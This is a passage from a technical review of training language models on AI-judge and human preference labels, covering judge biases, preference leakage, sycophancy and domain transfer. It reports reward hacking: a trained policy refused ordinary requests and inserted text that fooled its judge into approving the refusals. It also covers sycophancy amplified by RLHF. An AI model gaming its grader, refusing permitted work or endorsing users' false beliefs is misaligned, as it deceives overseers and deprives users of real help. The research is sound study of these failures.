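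The diminishing returns roughly match Gao and colleagues' formula. If a and b stay constant, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, while going from three to four adds 0.29 · b · d.

Liu and colleagues' results with reasoning judges show that even a high score from the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b in their experiment, can be misleading. Every policy they trained with a non-reasoning judge became over-optimised, and a larger judge only delayed this. Giving their 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

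The researchers trained an 8B Llama policy with a reasoning judge, and the policy scored highly. When they read more than 100 of its answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to catch this, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

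Language models often prefer their own answers when they act as judges, which researchers call self-preference. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to distinguish bias from justified preference, and found that judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at.

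But a model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to judge anyone's solution to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

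| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 52.8% | +10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

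Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The remainder was larger for some bigger models. Asking judges to reason first had mixed effects, although *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced the bias. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse, so those results are less certain than those from exam questions.

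Most of these errors would therefore remain if a developer switched to an unrelated judge of similar ability. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer more than half the time on the exam questions. Such labels would be bad for training even if none of the errors came from self-preference.

Judges also respond to the name attached to an answer. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), a preference score for Claude's text fell from 60% when the researchers labelled it correctly to 18% when they labelled it as Gemini's. Developers can easily avoid this by hiding the names.

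### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned copies against one another. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B.

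Their leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that average in relative terms. The score averages this percentage over both students.

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were equally good, this would mean each won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. The score was 16.4% for the students of Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

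GPT-4o and Llama may have been unfair judges despite the near-zero leakage score. The score only detects disagreement, and two judges that favour the same style will agree about which student is better. A judge from a different company may therefore share more of the teacher's preferences than a developer expects.

Leakage was weaker when the judge and teacher were less closely related:

| The judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
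|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

The training method also made a large difference. When a Mistral student learned first from human-written answers and then from the teacher's preference labels through DPO, its leakage score was only 5.2%. This suggests that copying a teacher's answers creates much more leakage than learning from its labels, though the comparison covers only one student model and one pair of teachers. In three model families, the smallest student had the highest score. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up surface features such as format.

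Other results support this explanation. The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%. Rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep their content lowered it to 9.0%. Leakage was also weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

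### How shared taste can look like good generalisation

If the same judge, or a related one, writes the training labels and grades the test, a policy can score well in a new domain without being any better there. This can happen because the policy carries a style the judge scores highly into every domain, whether or not its answers are still useful.

Suppose people prefer a trained policy to its SFT model in 60% of comparisons in the training domain and 50% in a new domain. Suppose also that the policy has learned a style that the judge rewards, which adds a fixed bonus to the difference between the two models' scores.

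| Who grades the answers | Training domain | New domain | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Judge with a bonus of 0.8 | 77% | 69% | 8 points |
| Judge with a bonus of 2.0 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

Training did not help in the new domain, but both judges' scores show a clear improvement there. The gap is also smaller in the more biased judge's scores, so the policy appears to generalise better.

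The over-optimised Llama policy is a real example. Liu and colleagues tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, to compare pairs of answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. Anyone who hadn't read the answers would have taken this for excellent generalisation. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trick would have worked on a less closely related judge. Two other small policies, based on Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark.

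A bias in the training signal can also spread to topics left out of training. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, but excluded all questions about work and family. The models came to favour the same side on those topics too. They also became worse at arguing the other side when asked to.

### Biases in human labels

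Human judges also have biases, including the preference for longer summaries that Lee and colleagues corrected for. Gao and colleagues mention that policies optimised in the InstructGPT setting sometimes wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

People can also reward answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A labeller could similarly prefer a confident but wrong answer if they have no time or means to check it.

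The judge's bias with the most developed theory is favouring answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when preference training increases sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief even when it's wrong. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

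Their central result is that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is the reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets 0.2 more reward than every correcting one. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.2) ≈ 2.7, and the model then agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds by 55, and the model agrees 96% of the time. A model that never agreed with the claim before training would not change, because it would have no agreeing answers to reinforce.

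Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward difference back to the labels. When optimisation is weak and the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the difference depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Counting the kinds of pair on which agreement usually wins can give the wrong answer. If labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time on nine kinds of pair and 5% of the time on a tenth, agreement usually wins on nine of the ten, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11, so the reward model will favour correction on average.

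To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled more answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

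The experiment measures reward models rather than the people or models that labelled their data, so it can't show how much of the preference for agreement came from people. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on rules or on other models, but an AI judge trained on human preferences could have the same bias. Shapira and colleagues also propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. They haven't tested this in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

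### Is human data noisy and AI data biased?

Human labels are certainly noisy, but they are also biased, because people prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them. This contradicts part of a common rule of thumb, which is that human labels are noisy but unbiased, while AI labels are consistent but biased.

AI labels aren't always consistent either, since position bias can make a judge contradict itself. AI judges have systematic biases, but Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that self-preference, one of the best known, comes mostly from ordinary difficulty in judging hard questions.

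Human and AI judges can disagree systematically even when people wrote the text being judged. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of feedback written by teaching assistants. Human raters gave one assistant much higher ratings than another, while the AI judge rated the two about equally. For a different pair, the AI judge reversed the human ranking. The paper recommends checking AI ratings against those of human experts on a representative sample.

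A test can reveal the harm from an error in the training labels only if it doesn't share that error. For example, if the labels are biased towards long answers, a test with the same bias will score the trained model as improved, while a test without it will show the damage. This applies whether people or models do the judging.

### Controls

No single control catches every error:

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
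|---|---|---|
| A judge unrelated to the labelling model or teacher | Self-preference and preference leakage | Tastes that most models share |
| Length correction | A bonus for longer answers | Other features of style |
| Blind human ratings | Tricks and tastes that affect only AI judges | Length, agreement with the user and plausible mistakes |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Any bias in a judge's taste | Tone, clarity and anything else the check leaves out |

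Checking whether a judge is unrelated to a model requires tracing the whole history of the model's training data. For example, a GPT-4 judge is related to any model trained on UltraFeedback's scores, because GPT-4 produced those scores, even if the model's developer never used GPT-4 directly.

Human labels can also help to correct a judge. Li and colleagues collected human judgements of pairs in which one answer came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's family. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to favour that model, by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this bias to 7.3 points. Asking it to reason first reduced it only to 15.6 points, and telling it to avoid the bias didn't help.

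A small human check can catch a serious error. With 300 blind ratings, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a true win rate of 50% from the 69% measured with the biased judge in the earlier example. The ratings would cost $300 to $3,000 at Lambert's prices.

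## Performance outside the training domain

Work on how preference training carries over to new domains usually starts from Kirk and colleagues' 2023 study. They compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions, using 7B policies. RLHF did better than SFT on new inputs, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. But when each model answered the same prompt 16 times, the RLHF policy's answers were much more alike than the SFT model's. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes good results on new prompts and less varied output. It adds that a model's probabilities may become a poorer guide to how often it is right.

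Kirk and colleagues' summarisation policies learned from human labels, so their result can't show whether policies trained with substitutes for those labels generalise as well. Later studies come closer to answering this, though none was designed to test it directly.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with newer models and more training methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested them on news articles, which are more formal and more than twice as long. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano compared each policy's summary with one written by a person.

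| Training on Reddit data only | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Llama: gap | Olmo: Reddit | Olmo: news | Olmo: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 | 41.78% | 39.14% | 2.64 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 | 43.09% | 39.04% | 4.05 |
| DPO, first run | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 | 40.74% | 41.70% | −0.96 |
| DPO, second run | 85.17% | 38.29% | 46.88 | 41.10% | 40.10% | 1.00 |
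| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 | 48.21% | 41.70% | 6.51 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 | 51.10% | 42.80% | 8.30 |

The Llama results match those of Kirk and colleagues. On news, PPO beat SFT by almost 24 points, even though it did worse on Reddit. With Olmo, PPO beat SFT on news by less than 3 points, and none of the methods in the table improved much on the untrained model.

On Llama, the policies from DPO's first run and from GRPO did almost equally well on news, at 58.09% and 58.78%. DPO's gap between Reddit and news was much larger, at 31.78 points compared with GRPO's 3.79, because DPO did so much better on Reddit. The gaps alone therefore make GRPO look far better at generalising. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had overfitted to features of the Reddit data. That may explain why most of its extra gain on Reddit didn't carry over, but its policy still improved on news by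 as much as GRPO's.

It is harder to argue that the second DPO run transferred well, because its win rate on news was only 2 points above SFT's. Only one of the two DPO runs started with SFT on Reddit summaries. Karouzos and colleagues describe the run with the 31.78-point gap as their standard recipe, which includes SFT, but its position in their results suggests that it skipped SFT. If so, the standard recipe had the 46.88-point gap, and DPO transferred much worse than GRPO after all.

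The ranking of methods also changed with the base model. Karouzos and colleagues tried two more offline methods. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT with a preference loss in one step. After SFT on Reddit, ORPO gave Olmo a news win rate of 54.00%, above GRPO's 42.80%. The same training gave Llama 35.30%, below GRPO's 58.78%. Two base models are too few to conclude that online methods generally transfer better than offline ones.

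### Human summaries from the new domain

The SFT stage often mattered more than the preference method. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of human-written Reddit and news summaries, then ran DPO on the Reddit preferences. The resulting model won 68.50% of comparisons on news, the best result without a teacher, and its training used no preference labels for news.

The order of the SFT data mattered too:

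| Training sequence for Llama | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, then SFT on news | 61.00% | 35.22% |
| SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit | 67.23% | 56.40% |
| SFT on news, then DPO on Reddit | 67.83% | 56.82% |
| SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 91.88% | 65.56% |

Oddly, finishing with news gave the worst result on news. Karouzos and colleagues think the late change of domain damaged skills the model had learned from the Reddit summaries. However, SFT on news alone gave 54.90%, so the Reddit stage must have made the model worse at learning from the news summaries, and they don't explain how.

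### A teacher's answers in the new domain

Karouzos and colleagues got much better results by replacing the human data with answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model wrote three summaries of each news article, and the researchers marked all three as better than the human-written summary without having a person or judge compare them. They used these pairs for both stages of training, or to train the reward model for PPO and GRPO.

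| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Best news win rate without teacher answers | With teacher answers | With 10% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.31% | 83.37% | 83.68% |
| DPO | 68.50% | 78.50% | 77.08% |
| KTO | 56.41% | 83.01% | 84.38% |
| ORPO | 57.10% | 82.38% | 82.58% |
| GRPO | 63.09% | 80.19% | Not tested |
| PPO | 60.14% | 61.42% | Not tested |

For Llama, SFT on the teacher's answers did as well as any method that also used the preference pairs, which suggests that the model gained from the content and style of the answers. Olmo improved to 70.54% with SFT and 72.26% with DPO, so the pairs may have helped it slightly.

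Cutting the data from about 287,000 articles to about 29,000 changed the news win rates by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The smaller set costs less to produce because a developer has to pay for a 70B model to write every answer.

PPO hardly benefited, and its reported results contain a discrepancy. In the results table, the Llama policy trained with PPO on teacher data won 71.87% of comparisons on Reddit, 10.45 points more than on news. The text of an earlier version of the paper gives 31.87%, 29.55 points less than on news, and describes this as a failure across domains. Each gap matches its own Reddit figure, so one of the figures is probably a typing error. Both gaps imply the same news win rate of 61.42%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between methods on news.

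### Why this is adaptation and not transfer

These policies were trained on news articles, so news was no longer an unseen domain. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a new domain by distillation from a stronger model's answers. It doesn't show that model labels generalise better than human labels.

A revised version of the study includes a more relevant test, in which Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on the teacher's answers to Reddit posts, using no training data from news, and then tested it on news.

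| Method | News win rate with human Reddit data | With teacher's Reddit data | With teacher's news data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.07% | 44.15% | 83.37% |
| DPO | 58.09% | 62.88% | 78.50% |

Replacing the human data improved performance by 8 points with SFT and 5 points with DPO, but the generalisation gaps stayed near 28 points. SFT on the teacher's news summaries gave a 47-point improvement, while SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries gave only about a sixth of that. For this small model, substitutes for human data transferred at least as well as the human data, but neither worked nearly as well as training on the new domain.

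Even that modest conclusion depends on the judge. When GPT-5-nano compared 200 of the teacher's news summaries with the human-written ones, it chose the teacher's 96.5% of the time. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would win about 96.5% of its test comparisons, whether or not human readers agreed with the judge. The teacher and the judge come from different companies, but they may still be biased towards the same kind of summary.

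The researchers checked the judge against people only on answers to engineering and cooking questions. Three volunteers compared 60 pairs in each domain. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62–80% of the time, while the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. This makes the judge about as reliable as one more volunteer. The researchers did not run the same check on the summaries, where the differences between methods were largest.

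The study also does not show how human and AI labels compare when everything else is equal, because the human data and the teacher data contained different answers, and always marking the teacher's answer as better is cruder than the labels a judge would give. In a direct comparison, people and a model would label the same answer pairs from one domain, a policy would be trained on each set of labels, and human raters would evaluate both policies in a second domain.

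### The loss of variety

The teacher's answers also made Llama's summaries much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article, a method similar to Kirk and colleagues'. A score of 0.46 means an average similarity of 0.54, and a score of 0.07 means 0.93.

| Method | Semantic diversity on news, human Reddit data | Teacher's news data |
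|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the first column, every other method scored lower than SFT, which supports Kirk and colleagues' finding that preference training reduces diversity. In the second column, SFT scored as low as any other method, so most of the loss there came from copying the teacher rather than from preference training.

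Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online methods preserve diversity better. This holds for the policies trained on teacher data, where PPO and GRPO kept about three times as much diversity as the others. On human Reddit data, however, PPO had the lowest diversity of all, below DPO. PPO also gained very little from the teacher's data, so it may have kept its diversity there because it learned less. GRPO's results support their view better, because it reached 80.19% on news and still scored 0.25 for diversity.

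Some loss of variety is welcome in a summary. Sixteen accurate summaries of one article should have much the same meaning, and variation between them may come from mistakes. To examine this, the researchers used another model to estimate how often one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their logical diversity score is

1 − (average probability of implication − average probability of contradiction).

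A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The SFT model trained on Reddit data scored 1.08, and the one trained on the teacher's news data scored 0.88, so the second model contradicted itself less. That is an improvement if the summaries are accurate, but a model that repeats the same mistake 16 times would also get a low score.

Repetition across different articles is harder to justify, and pairwise win rates don't reveal it. After DPO on teacher data, Llama used the same template to summarise articles on food trends, tourism in the Greek islands and the rules of football. Each summary began with what the article discusses, continued with what the author argues or advises, and ended with further recommendations from the article.

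### Cooking questions and harmful requests

The generalisation gap depends heavily on which two domains a study compares. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. Most gaps were small, and many were negative. Llama won 61–62% of comparisons on cooking questions after DPO on the engineering preferences, and 62.00% after GRPO.

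This is weak evidence of robust transfer. Untrained Llama already had a win rate of 61.37%, and the training had almost no effect on cooking answers, so there was little gain to transfer or lose. Improvement was possible, since SFT or ORPO on the teacher's cooking answers raised the win rate to about 76%.

Win rates can also hide a change in the kind of answer a model gives. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. After DPO on engineering answers, Llama explained that the vegetables soak up fat and stop it from smoking or catching fire. The models that had also trained on cooking data mentioned gravy, stock and mirepoix, the French name for the mixture. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge often scored engineering-style answers to cooking questions as helpful. The judge may have been right about the turkey answer, since it does address the user's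 question about fat, but a cook would probably also want to know about the gravy.

In the safety experiment, the researchers trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. They scored each model by the percentage of its responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. Llama scored 32.90% on the violent requests before this training. KTO on the cybercrime preferences raised this to 70.50%, but the same training after SFT on cybercrime examples reached only 35.50%. KTO on the teacher's responses to violent requests reached 95.50%.

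The teacher had instructions to refuse harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, which is close to what the moderation tool checks. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that the model is still useful. But the 70.50% result is good evidence that some preferences about harm carry over from one kind of crime to another.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

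Preference datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labelling rules, so a reward model trained on one may do poorly on another even if both are supposed to measure helpfulness. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), using labels from a weaker model. Researchers use this setting, called weak-to-strong generalisation, to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

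They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small reward model on half of the original labels and had it label the other half. A larger reward model then learned from those labels. The small models were Llama 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and the larger ones were 8B models from the same families. The results for two of the datasets, HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's helpfulness data, show how much accuracy can fall:

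| Llama reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, original HelpSteer3 labels | 74.03% | 52.96% |
| 8B, the 1B model's HelpSteer3 labels | 75.74% | 54.42% |
| 8B, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34% | 60.98% |
| 8B, original Anthropic labels | 67.76% | 72.64% |

The 8B student outperformed its weaker teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. A reward model trained on Anthropic's own labels was 18.22 points more accurate there. The gap was still 11.66 points when the student learned from the original HelpSteer3 labels instead of the teacher's, so that part came from the change of dataset. The other 6.56 points came from the teacher's labels.

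Across all 24 tests on a different dataset, the average shortfall was 6.37 points. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 points and the weak labels for 1.15, so about four fifths of the loss would have occurred even with the original labels.

The paper's results are more encouraging than its title and abstract, which suggest that what a model learns from weak labels does not carry over to other datasets. The student was more accurate than the model that labelled its data in 22 of the 24 tests, tied with it in one, and trailed it by 0.04 points in the other. Its average lead over that model was 2.4 points on other datasets, compared with 1.2 points on matched ones. The students' gains over their teachers did carry over, but they were too small to make up for the change of dataset.

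With the original labels, changing datasets lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, reward models trained on either of the other two were 3 to 7 points more accurate than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

### A comparison of human and AI labels

Le and colleagues did not set out to compare human labels with AI labels, but their results allow a rough comparison. People labelled HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data, while GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. A developer with no labels for one of the human datasets could train a reward model on the other human dataset or on UltraFeedback:

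| 8B reward model and test | Trained on the other human dataset | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, tested on Anthropic's data | 60.98% | 64.67% |
| Llama, tested on HelpSteer3 | 67.76% | 71.26% |
| Qwen, tested on Anthropic's data | 58.40% | 62.99% |
| Qwen, tested on HelpSteer3 | 65.36% | 69.73% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted unfamiliar human preferences better in all four cases, by 3.5 to 4.6 points. Dataset size can't fully explain this, because Anthropic's training set was about twice as large as UltraFeedback's.

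The prompts and answers differed too, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-4's labels were better. UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 different models, which may have given the reward models a wider range of examples. Its preferred answers are also closer in length to HelpSteer3's, averaging 275 tokens against 389, while those in Anthropic's data average 56. But if AI labels were generally much worse than human labels for training a reward model to predict new human preferences, the weakness should have appeared in this test.

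### Does fine-tuning damage general knowledge?

Le and colleagues propose that training on one dataset moves a model's internal representations, the vectors it computes for each token, towards features that are useful only for that dataset. To limit this, they keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the frozen copy's vectors.

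The penalty applies to the last layer, over the tokens of both answers, and λ is 0.0001. On Anthropic's data, the penalty raised the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.42% to 61.15%, slightly above that of the model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also rose, from 75.74% to 77.60%. Training took about 14% longer with the penalty.

Other ways of limiting the change helped less. On Anthropic's data, stopping early, training fewer added weights and penalising changes to the weights themselves each gained less than half as much. Le and colleagues also froze the reward models and fitted a simple linear classifier to their vectors. On Anthropic's data, the classifier reached 59.95% when the reward model had been trained with the penalty and 55.06% when it had not, so the penalty had helped the vectors retain more information about what people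 prefer.

Drift is only part of the explanation. A stronger penalty kept the vectors closer to the original model's but lowered accuracy, so some movement is necessary. With Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data from 59.39% to 56.82%. Averaged over all 24 tests, it removed most of the 1.15-point loss from weak labels, but it did not fix the 5.22-point loss that occurred even with the original labels. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

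These accuracy differences can affect which answers users see. Le and colleagues used Llama reward models trained on weak labels to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 53.55% of the time, and the model trained on HelpSteer3 was right 45.17% of the time, or 48.86% with the penalty. Le and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models.

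### DPO's implicit reward

DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, β · log(π / π₀), which researchers can test on stored pairs as they would any other reward model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected one five times as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.11 and 0.16, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly even though the preferred answer has become more likely.

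*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. The implicit reward could fit its training data but generalised less well. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. This matters most to developers who use a DPO policy to label new pairs for its next round of training.

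A drop of this size doesn't rule out useful transfer. Later Llama runs by Karouzos and colleagues test transfer indirectly, because they measure the quality of a policy's answers rather than its ranking of stored pairs. Of the two DPO runs on Reddit preferences, one beat SFT on news by 22 points and the other by 2. That 20-point gap is much larger than the average disadvantage Lin and colleagues measured.

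### Why more of the same prompts may not help

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give a mathematical reason why the range of training prompts matters. They assume that each answer's true reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features φ, written θ*·φ, where θ* are the true weights. The policy has its own learned weights θ. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(θ·φ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Training should bring θ to θ*.

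With the KL penalty set at 1, substituting this policy into the usual RLHF objective gives

J = (θ* − θ)·E[φ] + log Z,

where E[φ] is the average of the features over the policy's answers and Z is the rescaling constant. When we differentiate with respect to θ, two terms equal to E[φ] cancel, leaving

∇J = V(θ* − θ).

Here V is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If a feature never varies between those answers, its row in V is zero and training can't correct its weight.

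In an invented case, summaries have two features, brevity and the accuracy of quoted figures, with true weights of 1 and 2. The Reddit posts used for training contain no figures, so their summaries vary only in brevity. The matrix V then has 0.25 for brevity and 0 everywhere else. Starting from weights of zero, the gradient is (0.25, 0), so training raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0. On news articles, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a summary with accurate figures by e², or about 7.4. The trained policy leaves those odds unchanged, and training on more of the same Reddit posts would not change them.

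Li and colleagues prove that if the features vary enough in every direction, a sufficiently large set of prompts recovers the true weights exactly, with high probability. Real prompts rarely cover the whole feature space, so the researchers use a weaker assumption, that the part of any answer's features outside the covered directions shrinks as the dataset grows. Under this assumption, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most order 1/√n for n prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound.

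Training for a limited number of steps, T, adds another term. With ordinary gradient ascent, the term is of order T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With stochastic gradient ascent, which uses a sample of the prompts at each step, the term is of order T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. These are upper limits, and real training may do much better.

The bound applies to new prompts from the same population as the training prompts, so it gives no guarantee for a move from Reddit to news. It also assumes that the true rewards are available, so it does not account for errors by human labellers, judges or reward models. Coverage would still be necessary with a perfect judge.

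This reasoning fits the finding that 29,000 news articles worked about as well as 287,000. If the smaller set already covered the features that matter in news summaries, the remaining articles would have added little. A developer who knows the domain in which a small model will be used should therefore probably buy a modest sample of prompts from that domain before buying more labels, human or AI, for the original one.

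## How model size changes the result

Most of the studies described so far trained policies of only one size, usually 7B or 8B. They can show that a small model learns from machine feedback, but not whether it gains or loses more than a large model would.

### The missing comparison

To find out how policy size changes the result, researchers would have to train one policy on human labels and another on a model's labels for the same answers, at several policy sizes. People who didn't know which policy wrote which answer would then compare the two policies' answers to prompts from a domain left out of training. No published study seems to do all of this.

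Suppose people prefer the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels in 44% of comparisons at 1B parameters and in 50% at 8B. Replacing human labels would then lower the smaller model's win rate by 6 points more than the larger model's. With 300 comparisons at each size, the standard error of that difference is √(0.25/300 + 0.25/300), or 4.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 800 at each size, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

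This experiment would use OpenAI's 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, which are free. Relabelling them with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $410, and the 1,600 blind comparisons would cost $1,600 to $16,000 at Lambert's prices.

Some studies partly fit the description. *Users as Annotators* (2025) covers DPO on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20,000 labels per run, but the labels came from 400 simulated users, and a reward model determined which answers won. Xia and colleagues state that the source of their "human" labels varies. In one summarisation experiment, GPT-4o-mini supplied those labels and also graded the trained policies.

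A run with human data is also necessary to find out what causes any damage. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), people had written both answers in every DPO pair, yet training lowered the probability that the models gave to human answers in every combination of model and dataset. If a model had written the answers, researchers could easily have blamed the AI data for an effect of DPO itself.

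### General ability after preference training

The best-known evidence about size comes from models trained with human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published eight months before Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained Anthropic models of up to 52B parameters. They measured the models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion.

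RLHF made the smaller models worse at these tests. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed about the same when it had some. Bai and colleagues called the improvement an "alignment bonus", in contrast to the alignment tax on small models.

The same pattern appeared in Python programming, although the preference data contained very little code. The gains for large models were modest, and giving the original coding model a better prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. The gains may therefore have come from following instructions more closely rather than from any new skill.

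The results also have a serious confound, which the researchers mention in a footnote. The human feedback was collected on answers from 52B models, so it was close to on-policy for the largest model and off-policy for all the others. Small models might have lost less if people had labelled answers from those models instead. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which exaggerates the differences between sizes but doesn't necessarily explain why RLHF made small models worse.

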